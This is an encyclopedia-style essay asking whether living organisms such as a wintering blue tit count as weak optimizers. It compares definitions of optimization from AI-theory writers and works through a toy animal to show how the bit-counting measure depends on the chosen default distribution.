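# Whether Evolved Organisms Are Weak Optimizers

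## The claim and the argument for it

An optimizer, in the loosest sense, is a system that brings about outcomes ranking high on some ordering, as a chess program brings about won games. Some writers hold that every living thing is a weak optimizer, since staying alive and reproducing are difficult and most things an organism could do would kill it. Others reply that an organism only regulates itself, or only carries out what natural selection produced before its birth. The dispute belongs partly to biology and partly to the philosophy of agency, and much of it is about what "optimizer" should mean.

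### A small bird in winter

*Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter* (Brodin, Nilsson and Nord, 2017) describes what a blue tit must do to survive winter in a northern forest. The bird weighs 10 to 13 grams and keeps its body at 41–43 °C by day, in air that may be 70 or 80 degrees colder. It cannot feed in the dark, so each day it has to put on fat equal to almost 10% of its lean body mass, which it burns overnight. Small birds cannot store large reserves (Broggi, Nilsson and colleagues, 2019, *Mass or pace*), so they cannot rely on fat from a good week to get through a bad one.

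Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, concludes that small birds should neither minimize nor maximize their fat, because a lean bird is more likely to starve and a fat one is more likely to be killed by a predator. Extra weight makes a bird less agile when a sparrowhawk or pygmy owl attacks, and looking for food exposes it more than sitting in cover. At dusk, northern birds seek out sheltered roosts, fluff up their feathers and tuck in poorly insulated parts such as the bill, according to *Age-dependent effects of predation risk on night-time hypothermia*. The tit may also let its temperature fall to about 35 °C, which saves energy but probably makes it slower to react if a predator finds it.

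To work out the best way through such a winter, Brodin and his co-authors built a model in which the bird picks one of at most six behaviours every five minutes, day and night: forage hard, forage cautiously, rest, cool down, warm up, or stay cool. A computer works backwards from the end of winter and finds, for each step, the behaviour that gives the best chance of living until spring. The researchers do the optimizing in this exercise, and the dispute is over whether the bird does any.

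Physiologists call part of what the bird is doing homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within the range that life requires despite disturbances. The quantities that must stay within limits, such as body temperature, blood sugar, and water content, are called essential variables. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that an animal can live freely in a changing world because its internal environment stays nearly constant. The American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* explains that the textbook comparison with a thermostat came from the cyberneticists, the mid-twentieth-century theorists of feedback and control, rather than from Bernard or Cannon.

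Homeostasis includes behaviour as well as chemistry. The online encyclopedia Citizendium counts the mechanism by which a thirsty land animal seeks and drinks water as homeostatic. This matters because the argument that organisms are optimizers is about what they do.

### The argument in numbered steps

The argument circulates informally and has no canonical statement, so the version below is a reconstruction. In it, an action sequence is an ordered list of an organism's actions over some period, one per time step. A sequence is viable if the organism stays within the limits of survival throughout.

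1. To survive and reproduce, an organism must keep its essential variables within limits despite disturbances.
2. Only a tiny fraction of the action sequences open to the organism does so.
3. Organisms reliably produce sequences from that fraction.
4. Whatever reliably hits a small target that it would otherwise probably miss is an optimizer, to the degree that hitting the target was improbable.

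Conclusion: organisms are optimizers, though weak ones.

Premise 1 is ordinary physiology. Premise 3 needs a slightly charitable reading, since many young tits die before spring, but the claim is only that they stay viable for far longer than a creature acting at random would. The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is a claim about quantity that nobody can check without first deciding which actions to count and how likely each would be. Premise 4 is close to a definition, and a reader who rejects it can accept the first three premises and still deny the conclusion.

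Much of the reasoning behind the first two premises appears in *Explaining the Very Improbable*, the opening chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins 1996, first published in 1986). Dawkins asks what makes a swallow complex and a mountain simple, given that any particular heap of rocks is as improbable as any other. He compares living things to an open bicycle lock. Each of the lock's 4,096 positions is equally unlikely to turn up on a random spin, but only one opens it, and the manufacturer chose that position in advance. Similarly, living things can do something that is specifiable without hindsight, which is to stay alive, and however many ways of being alive there are, there are "vastly more ways of being dead". Dawkins adds that staying alive takes work. A living body differs from its surroundings in temperature, acidity and water content, and these differences fade when the work stops.

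Premise 2 is about a different probability, though. Dawkins imagines throwing a swallow's cells together at random and asks whether the lump would fly, while premise 2 concerns a finished swallow, with its wings and nerves in place, doing random things. The odds in one case do not determine the odds in the other. A well-built body might make survival fairly easy, in which case the improbability would lie mostly in building the body.

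In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a quantitative version of premise 4. He starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and a default distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have without optimization. If *p* is the total probability, under that distribution, of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Opening Dawkins's lock on the first try has a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits. The figure measures how improbable the result was and leaves out the search effort, which is called optimization pressure. Introductory explanations of AI safety use the same idea without the logarithm, treating behaviour that would be very unlikely from a randomly acting system as one sign of an optimizer.

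Premise 4 omits a caution that Yudkowsky gave. If a coin always lands heads, nobody needs to suppose that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" explains the facts more simply. Describing a system as an optimizer is worth the added complexity when an observer can disturb the system and cannot predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The tit seems to meet that condition. Someone who empties the nearest feeder cannot predict which twig the bird will search next, but can still bet with some confidence that it will have enough fat by dusk. This supports the argument better than improbability alone does.

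### Natural selection, fitness and three separate questions

Natural selection occurs wherever organisms vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and the variations affect how many offspring they have. If some tits cool down at night slightly more safely, more of them live to breed, their young tend to cool down in the same way, and after enough generations most tits do. A trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce is an adaptation. In *Falling Into Place*, Tooby (2012) describes the process as a ratchet in which copying errors that make an organism worse at replicating disappear with their bearers, while the occasional error that improves replication becomes more common. Physical systems generally drift towards disorder, and Tooby regards natural selection as the only natural process that pushes populations towards more functional organization.

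Fitness is roughly the expected number of an organism's offspring that survive to reproduce. Inclusive fitness also counts the help the organism gives to the reproduction of its relatives, with less weight for more distant ones. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the view that fitness is the goal evolution set for organisms. It calls the common statement that evolution optimized humans for fitness a shorthand that is technically incorrect.

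That shorthand also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether natural selection optimizes is a question about populations over many generations. In *Outline of an existentialist theory of evolution*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette doubts that it does. He argues that the criterion for survival is not given from outside, since a herbivore has to outrun carnivores only because there are carnivores. He prefers the mathematical notion of a fixed point, a form that persists once it has arisen. In *Theory of evolution*, he adds the example of bees and the flowers they visit. The bees' colour vision and the flowers' colours suit each other, and neither came first as a standard for the other to meet.

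Dawkins and Tooby both explain the improbable organization of living bodies by natural selection, so anyone who counts selection as an optimizing process will agree that organisms are products of optimization. But a product of optimization need not be an optimizer. Yudkowsky's example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla, and a parked Corolla does not steer anything toward an outcome.

The numbered argument addresses whether the organism itself optimizes during its life, which is the only one of these questions that is about the tit in January. Records from Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where ornithologists have ringed and weighed great tits since 1947, bear directly on it. After pesticides wiped out the local sparrowhawks in the late 1950s, the tits became heavier by an average of 0.9 grams, about 5% of their lean mass. When the hawks recovered in the 1970s, the extra weight disappeared.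 Brodin reports that the ornithologists had caught many of the birds repeatedly and could see that individuals had put on weight, so the adjustment took place within lifetimes and not through selection replacing light birds with heavy ones. This doesn't show that any bird weighed one risk against the other, since an inherited rule such as "carry less fat where hawks are about" would produce the same figures.

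A yes to either question about selection does not imply that individual organisms optimize. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer modeled selection among players of a game. Some players inherited a strategy, and others inherited a rule for choosing the best reply to whatever the population did last period. The players with the rule need not drive out the others, so selection may preserve individuals that don't optimize even where optimizing ones are possible. There are also reasons to expect some individuals to optimize. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* offers the guess that selection tends to produce creatures that predict and adjust for themselves when the environment varies too much from place to place for fixed rules to work. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes this as two nested levels, in which a slow outer process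 of death and reproduction constrains a fast and possibly misguided inner one.

### Two senses of "weak"

The word "weak" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that organisms do optimize, but badly, as a beginner plays real chess badly. Or it may mean that organisms meet only a loose definition of optimizing and would fail a stricter one, in which case they may not really be optimizing at all.

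Both meanings of weakness appear in a note on the online essay *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. In the note, the writer withdraws the title's claim because it relied on a colloquial definition of an optimizer when the strict one was needed, which is weakness in the loose-definition sense. The writer also treats weakness as a matter of degree, describing a "mediocre optimizer" as one that works through proxies or fails to carry out the best solution it can see.

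If "weak" means a low degree of optimization, it fits poorly with the premises. Premise 4 says that the smaller the target, the greater the optimization. A viable fraction of one in a million would give an organism a score of about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40. If nearly everything would kill the bird, it is hard to conclude that the bird optimizes only a little. The low-degree reading could still hold if one scores the organism per decision, since many small choices may each add very little to a large total. It could also hold if one ranks outcomes more finely than alive and dead, and compares the bird with the best that a bird in its place could have done. Either change would have to be added to the four premises.

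The loose-definition reading avoids this problem, but if organisms are optimizers only because the definition is broad, the conclusion adds nothing about planning, goals or choice to premises 1 to 3.

### The main replies

Several replies attack different steps of the argument. One rejects premise 4 in favor of a stricter definition. *The ground of optimization*, for instance, defines an optimizing system by its tendency to reach a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points despite disturbances. Other writers require internal search, meaning that the system generates several candidate actions and chooses among them by a criterion it represents. Dovetail, a group working on the theory of agents, acknowledges in its short guide *Optimization* that researchers have not settled the matter.

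One objection to premise 2 is that the viable fraction is tiny only relative to an unfair default distribution. For example, almost anything a bird does will look impressive compared with random muscle twitches.

Critics can also accept the biology but hold that keeping within limits is mere regulation, or satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough without seeking the best. A related reply is that the organism executes adaptations, and that whatever optimizing took place was done by selection among its ancestors. Some critics also doubt that survival is the right ordering to score organisms on, since animals risk their lives to breed and people have starved themselves for a cause.

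## Four definitions of an optimizer, applied to living things

Whether to accept premise 4, that reliably hitting a small target makes something an optimizer, depends on what "optimizer" means. Writers use at least four definitions, which classify even very simple things differently. The test cases are a bottle cap, a thermostat, a bubble rising in boiling water, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a tree and a mammal. Most people would want to say that the cap is not an optimizer and that at least some mammals are, so it counts against a definition if it implies otherwise in either case.

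All four definitions come from people who study AI and want to know when a program is pursuing a goal. Several appeared on the online forum LessWrong. The definitions are not specific to programs, and the posts also discuss trees, dogs and livers.

### Improbable results

Yudkowsky's definition is the closest to premise 4. It measures optimization by how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been by default, regardless of what goes on inside the system.

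Daniel Filan objects to definitions of this kind in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Water in a bottle would probably evaporate or spill if the lid were missing or had a hole in it. An intact lid therefore makes the water much more likely to stay in the bottle, but the lid is only a rigid object that somebody shaped for that purpose.

Filan admits that Yudkowsky's caution about simpler explanations answers this, since the lid is just "a rigid object of a certain shape". But Filan is uncomfortable with the answer, because someone with a program's source code can work out everything the program will do, including its mistakes, without needing to call it an optimizer. It would be odd if a program stopped being an optimizer because someone had read its code.

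He therefore offers a second counterexample, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe, so this answer doesn't apply to it. If Filan's liver failed, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be without one. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. So on a definition like Yudkowsky's, his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan thinks it more correct to say that the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

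Readers of the post suggested repairs. One proposed calling the cap and the liver "downstream" of an optimizer, because optimizing processes produced both. The reply was that, as worded, this would also put the earth's crust downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so "health optimizer" describes it better. Another proposal was that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of acting on the system, and a link from awareness to action that tends to raise some score. This would exclude the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver would not count as an optimizer of bank balances, because it senses blood but not bank accounts.

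The proposal about sensing supports the argument about the tit because it gives a reason to score the bird on survival. A tit senses cold, hunger and hawks, and its behaviour changes with them. Without such a reason, survival might look like an arbitrary choice, since anyone can find an ordering on which a given object scores well. There is no similar reason to score a liver on money.

All six test cases pass if improbability is the only criterion. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree or two, which a heater switching on and off at random would not. A bubble reaches the surface far more dependably than a speck moving at random. Yudkowsky's caution about simpler descriptions rules out the cap and the bubble, since "steam is lighter than water" predicts nearly everything the bubble does. It probably rules out the thermostat too, because the thermostat's whole rule fits in a sentence. For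 the bacterium, the tree and the mammal, an observer can predict the outcome more easily than the steps.

With the caution attached, the definition draws the line about where a defender of the argument would want it, but the line's position depends on what the observer knows. A biologist who could compute every turn a bacterium makes would have as little need for the word "optimizer" as Filan's reader of source code.

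### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which Abram Demski quotes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), avoids this dependence on the observer. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function, which is a rule that gives each option a score. The system must represent this rule explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it physically runs, however good or bad the results. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no such algorithm, although people optimized its design.

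Data on behaviour, such as the weights of the Wytham tits, therefore can't settle the question by themselves.

Most of the test cases don't meet this definition. A thermostat represents a target, but it compares one reading with one setting and then switches the heater, without generating alternatives. A bubble represents nothing, and a tree has no obvious place to store and score a list of plans.

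Some organisms do try out alternatives by acting in the world. A climbing plant sweeps its shoots about and grows along whatever support they meet. A bacterium tests a direction by swimming in it. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* distinguishes this kind of process from a search among things in a model, which is what a person making a plan or a route-finding program does. The essay counts a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water flowing downhill as optimizing directly over things in the world. Hubinger and his co-authors require a search inside the system, so the plant's shoots and the bacterium's trial swims don't count under their definition.

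The mammal is harder to classify. A person choosing between two routes to the station clearly considers alternatives, but several readers of the definition have doubted that humans meet its other condition, since presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function that the rest of the brain tries to maximize. If humans fail, the definition excludes everything alive, and it is hard to see what use the word "optimizer" would have outside computer science.

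A defender could relax the requirement and apply it task by task. Someone who compares two routes by journey time represents journey time while comparing them. On that reading, humans are optimizers some of the time and for some things. This still gives the numbered argument little support, because it needs organisms to be optimizers with respect to staying alive, and choosing the quicker route to the station isn't a search for ways to survive.

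### Coming back after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same targets when something disturbs it on the way. Yudkowsky's definition is also based on behaviour, but it measures how improbable the final state is rather than whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance.

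Flint begins with a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program continues from the new number and still arrives at about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Builders putting up a house recover in a similar way, replacing a wall if it disappears overnight. If Flint moves his dog a few inches while it sleeps, it still finds its water bowl. Billiard balls and satellites don't qualify, because moving a ball changes where it comes to rest, and a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit.

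A tree is the main biological case in the essay. Flint imagines it in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with soil below and air above. Most arrangements of the atoms in that region would give a thin gas. A tiny fraction would include fertile soil, and an even smaller fraction would include a living tree. The basin of attraction is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, including a seed in the ground. The targets are the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology, soil and air allow. If someone moves the soil around, strips off leaves or saws off a branch, the tree will have a different shape but will still grow towards full size. Flint adds that it can sprout a new trunk after being cut through at the base.

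He then looks for the part that does the optimizing and concludes that there isn't one. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it isn't in the sealed region driving the growth. DNA is in the region, but every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the cell's machinery and the energy and water that the whole tree collects. He treats the liver in the same way, as a necessary part of an optimizing system made up of the person earning money and the economy. Optimizing is a property of that whole system, so it can't be assigned to the liver alone.

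If he is right, his definition supports at most the claim that an organism and its surroundings together form an optimizing system, not that the organism itself is an optimizer. Dovetail tries to justify a stronger claim in *Optimizer*. If two states of the world differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, that is good evidence that the region is doing the optimizing. A tit would pass this test, because a dead tit doesn't gain fat by dusk. But Filan's liver would pass too, because his bank balance wouldn't grow if his liver failed. The test therefore identifies parts that are necessary for optimization, which may not be optimizers themselves.

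The bottle cap does not meet the definition for two related reasons. The water starts and ends inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

This verdict is a problem for the argument about organisms. A tit that survives from January to March has also only remained within a set of configurations, and if it leaves the set it doesn't return. Described as "staying alive", survival looks just like water staying in a bottle. But the tit does pass if we choose narrower targets, such as a certain temperature and weight. A tit that has cooled to 35 °C overnight warms up again to its daytime temperature, and a bird that is lean in the morning is fatter by dusk. Within the wide range of conditions it can survive, the bird keeps moving back towards a small part of the range, and its survival is a result of those returns.

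The other cases are easier. A thermostat, together with its room and heater, meets Flint's definition because the room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. A bacterium in a drop of water with sugar at one end also meets it, since it will head for the sugar again if someone moves the bacterium. A bubble in a pan is like Flint's example of a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. It will reach the surface from anywhere in the pan, even if pushed sideways.

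### How robust, how divided and how easy to redirect

Flint's definition makes optimizing a matter of degree, and he proposes three measures of it. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance the system can undergo, and how severe they can be, without changing where it tends to go. A ball in a valley still ends up at the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball gets there despite the barrier. Flint describes the ball alone as showing a weak degree of optimization.

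Organisms aren't weak in this sense, although it is a reasonable one. Flint says no man-made system can gather and use resources as flexibly as a tree, or recover from comparable dismemberment. By this measure, the tree is one of the stronger optimizers and the bubble is a weak one.

Duality is the extent to which one can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. A robot moving a vase is easy to divide this way. Such systems tend to be fragile because, although the robot can handle many disturbances to the vase, a small fault in the robot stops everything. A tree hardly divides at all. Mammals presumably fall in between, since a small brain injury can disable an animal in a way that no small injury disables a tree.

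A system is retargetable if a microscopic change to it could make it reach a different target just as well. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells could make it move the vase to another table. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Moving the dog's bowl doesn't retarget the dog, because it is still looking for water.

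A thermostat, which has a dial, is much easier to retarget than a tree. Retargetability is therefore a poor measure of how powerful an optimizer is. It comes closer to measuring whether the target is in one accessible place, which is also what Hubinger and his co-authors wanted to capture by requiring an explicit objective.

### The objection from entropy

Flint notes that any sealed system, including any trees in it, eventually runs down into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing tends towards its target forever. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or adding a time limit.

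A commenter on the essay argued that the problem starts much earlier. Entropy measures how many arrangements of atoms fit a given rough description, and in a closed system it tends to increase. Suppose someone seals up soil, air and fungal spores, and a mushroom grows. The atoms can form a grown mushroom in vastly more ways than they could form the original soil with its nutrients. The target set is therefore larger than the starting set, but the definition requires it to be smaller. A time limit doesn't help, since this is already true on the day the mushroom appears. One could describe the configurations more coarsely, so that mushrooms count as special, but the commenter saw no rigorous way to do it.

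A reply defended a more careful form of the other repair, in which the system needs an outside source of low-entropy power and somewhere to get rid of entropy. If the system narrows its possibilities by some number of bits, it has to get rid of at least that many bits of entropy. This seems right for organisms, which take in food or sunlight and give off heat. But Flint introduces optimizing systems as physically closed, while on the reply's account a living thing could be one only if it had something outside to feed on and somewhere to lose heat.

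### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski suggests that people use "optimizer" for two different things, which he calls selection and control. He warns that he has no precise formal statement of the difference.

Selection is what a typical optimization program does. It constructs a candidate, measures how good it is, and tries again, perhaps millions of times, before it delivers one final answer. A bad candidate wastes only computing time, and trying it doesn't change how good the next will be. Control is what a heat-seeking missile does. It uses sensors to steer along a single path. It can't go back and try another, and each turn affects which turns are available later.

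The computer running Brodin's model of the wintering tit compares the possible behaviours and keeps the best, so it is a selector. The tit itself is a controller because it has only one attempt at the winter, which ends if it forages too boldly and a hawk catches it.

The difference affects how one can measure optimization. A selector's options are explicit, so an observer can compare the chosen one with one drawn at random. A controller's target is small only by comparison with paths that the controller never took. Demski points out that somebody has to decide what those paths were and what an un-optimized path would look like, and often has to infer what the controller was aiming at. He calls this judgement very subjective. Premise 2, which says that only a tiny fraction of action sequences keep an organism alive, is a judgement of this kind.

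Demski goes through several cases in rough order of sophistication. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or means of acting. Thermostats sense the temperature and correct it. Plants are "like very complex thermostats", with no visible target stored anywhere, but they achieve complicated things in complicated environments. Guided missiles may use simple models of the world without searching them. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible ones. Only the chess program clearly meets the definition given by Hubinger and his co-authors, and Demski objects that things start to look like agents somewhere before that point.

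Demski would rather keep both concepts than choose between them. He also suggests that somebody might invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and feedback devices high, whether or not they search. Such a measure would suit the argument about organisms well, but he doesn't supply one.

The boundary between selectors and controllers is hard to draw. Demski considers saying that selectors get perfect information about each option, but some search programs work with rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He also considers saying that a controller's earlier choices change its later ones. His counterexample is a gambler who plays a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The machines never change, but each bad pull costs money, so Demski still counts the gambler's problem as one of control. A tit deciding whether to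 try an unfamiliar feeder is in much the same position.

The best rule he finds is that a selector needs only its final result to be good, while a controller needs to do well all along. Natural selection doesn't fit even this rule, since he regards it as obviously a selection process, but it has no final result and the organisms live and die along the way. *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”* gives a reason to call evolution a controller too. People trying to wipe out a virus find that it keeps mutating, as though something were steering towards its survival. The essay describes evolution as searching by repeated control, whereas humans control by repeated search.

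Demski ends by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a thing rather than two kinds of thing, and says he is probably still somewhat confused. Even so, the distinction is clear enough to classify the test cases. The thermostat, bacterium and tree are controllers. A mammal is a controller that contains a selector when it plans. The cap is neither, and neither is the bubble, which has nothing to sense or steer with.

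### The bacterium and the bubble

A commenter on *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers, and compared a bubble in a pan of boiling water to a bacterium. The bubble forms near the bottom, moves towards lower pressure, grows, sometimes splits and vanishes at the surface. The bacterium moves towards sugar, grows, divides and eventually dies. On this view, people see nothing agent-like in the bubble because they know its physics and can make more bubbles by turning on the stove, but they see something agent-like in the bacterium because they don't know how it works.

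One reply to this was that a machine running a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options still seems to be optimizing, even though we can fully understand it and build it whenever we like. The reply is persuasive, though limited in scope. Ignorance may explain why people sympathize with worms, but a complete explanation of how something optimizes doesn't show that it isn't optimizing.

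In another LessWrong discussion of the comparison, someone asked what the internal difference was supposed to be. One commenter answered that some bacteria evaluate alternatives by trying a direction, checking something like the local sugar concentration, and carrying on or turning accordingly, while a bubble only reacts. The commenter put both on a single spectrum of control procedures, with the bubble near the bottom because it works only in water of the right temperature and pressure.

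The answer also mentioned a world model. The bacterium's chemical state changes with the sugar outside and affects what it does next, so that state serves as a very small model of the surroundings. But the commenter acknowledged that natural selection evaluates alternatives without a separate model, in which case evaluation matters more than the model.

Another participant thought that evolution had optimized bacteria but that bacteria were not optimizers themselves. On this view, animals start to count as optimizers when they plan using internal representations of the world. When asked about fish, sea cucumbers and plants, the participant proposed learning from delayed reward as the minimum requirement. An organism qualifies if a change in reward can lastingly change its strategy, even while the reward is absent. Having a nervous system isn't enough if the creature only reacts to its immediate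 surroundings.

Evaluating alternatives seems sufficient to separate the bacterium from the bubble. In principle, one could block the bacterium's sensing and leave its swimming intact, and it would then wander. A bubble has no sensing to block, only the forces that lift it. The bacterium also swims in several directions, whereas a bubble has the option of going down only in someone's description of it. The commenter who proposed the test of sensing and options was still content to let bubbles count for anyone who describes them that way.

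Learning is a much stricter requirement. Many mammals meet it, but thermostats don't, and neither do bacteria on the participant's account. A reviewer writing beneath *The ground of optimization* also thinks Flint left out learning. The reviewer points out that Flint's definition is essentially that of an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of changing systems, and proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer says, bacteria count as optimizing for infection and runaway global warming counts as optimizing for heat. This is a good reason to distinguish agents from attractors, but it doesn't show that "optimizer" has to mean "agent".

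### Verdicts on the six cases

None of these definitions is generally accepted. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail says that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. An answer on the forum page *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* gives a rough criterion by which things are more like optimizers the more successfully they reach a target from any starting point and despite any obstacle.

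Most attempts to define optimization count any system with an attractor as optimizing, even a very simple one. Many people would resist this, since most are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail tends to accept the simple attractors anyway and to say that the interesting optimizers are agents. It still doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimizer. In this sense organisms are certainly optimizers, but so is a ball in a valley, and the numbered argument was presumably meant to establish more than that about a tit.

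Some verdicts in the table come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest follow from applying the definitions as stated. "With the caution" refers to Yudkowsky's caution about simpler descriptions.

| Case | Improbably good outcome | Internal search with an explicit objective | Robust convergence on a small target | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes; no with the caution | No | No, since water that escapes doesn't return | Neither |
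| Thermostat | Yes; probably no with the caution | No, since it has a target but no alternatives | Yes, together with the room and heater | Control |
| Rising bubble | Yes; no with the caution | No | Yes, weakly | Neither |
| Bacterium | Yes | No, since it tries directions by swimming in them | Yes, given food and somewhere to lose heat | Control |
| Tree | Yes | No | Yes, strongly | Control |
| Mammal | Yes | Disputed, even for humans | Yes, strongly | Control, with selection inside when it plans |

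## Counting the action sequences that keep an organism alive

Premise 2 is that only a tiny fraction of the action sequences open to an organism would keep it alive. Nobody can list everything a blue tit might do, but an invented animal can be simple enough for an exact count. Even then, the fraction depends heavily on choices the person counting has to make.

### The formula

Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering of outcomes and a default distribution. If an outcome *x* occurs, then

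optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

where P is the default probability. This is the same quantity as the log₂(1/*p*) given earlier, and each extra bit halves the probability.

In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair illustrates how to measure optimization in bits with three coins that somebody wants to land heads. The probability of getting three heads by chance is 1/8, so that result counts as 3 bits. Two heads count as only 1 bit, because half of the eight equally likely results have at least two heads.

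The ordering alone doesn't give a number. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system's state is improving, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually requires something more, such as a probability distribution. Most of the trouble with premise 2 comes from choosing that distribution.

### A toy animal

The toy animal has two essential variables, energy and warmth. Both start at 2, and the animal dies if either reaches 0 or 4. At each step it does one of three things:

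- It eats, which raises energy by 1 and lowers warmth by 1.
- It warms itself, which lowers energy by 1 and raises warmth by 1.
- It does something else, such as singing, which lowers both by 1.

If the organism eats first, energy rises to 3 and warmth falls to 1. Eating again or singing would then take warmth to 0, so the only safe action is to warm itself, which returns both variables to 2. If it warms itself first, by the same reasoning it has to eat next. If it sings first, it is still alive with both variables at 1, but any next action takes at least one of them to 0.

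A viable sequence of 20 steps therefore consists of ten pairs, each either "eat, then warm" or "warm, then eat". This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 viable sequences out of 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 possible sequences.

An animal that chooses among the three actions at random, with equal probability, survives 20 steps about once in 3.4 million attempts. If we take that animal as the default, one that does survive scores 21.7 bits. Yudkowsky usually applies his measure to outcomes, but in *Measuring Optimization Power* he also allows scoring a plan against all possible plans, as this calculation does.

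Premise 2 is plainly true of this animal, yet it can easily stay alive by raising whichever variable is lower. The viable fraction is tiny because an animal acting at random has to survive ten pairs of actions in a row, with a 2 in 9 chance each time, and those chances multiply. So a tiny viable fraction doesn't show that survival takes much skill.

### How weak is a survivor?

The score of 21.7 bits is the same for every viable sequence. Suppose one of the 1,024 viable sequences is better than the rest, perhaps because it leaves the animal in the best condition to breed. The probability of hitting that sequence by default is 1 in 3²⁰, which corresponds to 31.7 bits. Survival accounts for 21.7 of these, and choosing the best viable sequence would add the remaining 10.

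By this measure, a weak optimizer is one that finds a sequence in the viable set but does little to pick out the better ones. An animal whose sequence ranks in the middle of the survivors scores 22.7 bits, only one more than the worst survivor and 9 below the maximum.

The animal is not very weak by this standard, since it gets more than two thirds of the possible bits just by surviving. Without a ranking of survivors, it doesn't look weak at all. A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* suggested measuring a strategy by its "regret", which is how far its payoff falls short of the best possible one. If the only outcomes are alive and dead, every survivor has a regret of zero. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a measure intended partly for weak optimizers, which counts how many standard deviations the result lies above the default average. If survival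 is worth 1 and death 0, the toy animal's result is about 1,845 standard deviations above the default average.

Anyone who calls organisms weak optimizers as a matter of degree therefore has to say what makes one way of surviving better than another. The obvious measure for evolved organisms is the number of surviving offspring, but producing them is a different goal from staying alive.

### What changes the score

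If the animal has to survive 40 steps, there are 2²⁰ viable sequences out of 3⁴⁰, and the score doubles to 43.4 bits. The animal is no better at surviving than it was before, although it seems fair to give more credit for surviving longer. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair suggests using "optimization power" only for bits per unit of time, since power in physics is energy per unit of time, and calling the total something else. By that measure, the toy animal has a power of about 1.1 bits per step over either period.

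Even after dividing by time, the score still depends on the number of available actions. Suppose the animal has ten actions available and eight of them are useless, each lowering both variables by 1. There are still 1,024 viable sequences, but the total is now 10²⁰, so the score rises to 56.4 bits, or 2.8 per step. The animal eats and warms itself exactly as before, and the extra 34.7 bits come from adding seven useless actions that it doesn't take.

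A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point with a more extreme case. In one outcome, the laws of physics continue to hold, and the commenter added "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics" to the list of alternatives. If all the outcomes count equally, anything that leads to the first one looks like a superb optimizer. The commenter concluded that the measure needs to account somehow for what would have happened anyway.

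The effect of the eight useless actions on the score depends on their probabilities. If they are just finer descriptions of "something else" and together keep its old probability of one third, the score stays at 21.7 bits. If all ten actions are equally likely, the score goes up. More generally, if the default animal eats with probability *q* and warms itself with the same probability, it survives each pair with probability 2*q*² and all ten pairs with probability (2*q*²)¹⁰. The score therefore depends on how often the default animal does something useful, which can't be learned by counting actions.

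A dormant spore is the opposite case. Suppose it survives all 20 steps whatever it does. Its default probability of survival is then 1, so it scores zero, even though it survives just as the animal does. Premise 2 is about behaviour, not the building of bodies, so the spore gets no credit for its tough coat, although the coat is an improbable arrangement of matter and some people will find this unfair. Similarly, the better an animal's body protects it from its mistakes, the fewer bits its behaviour can score.

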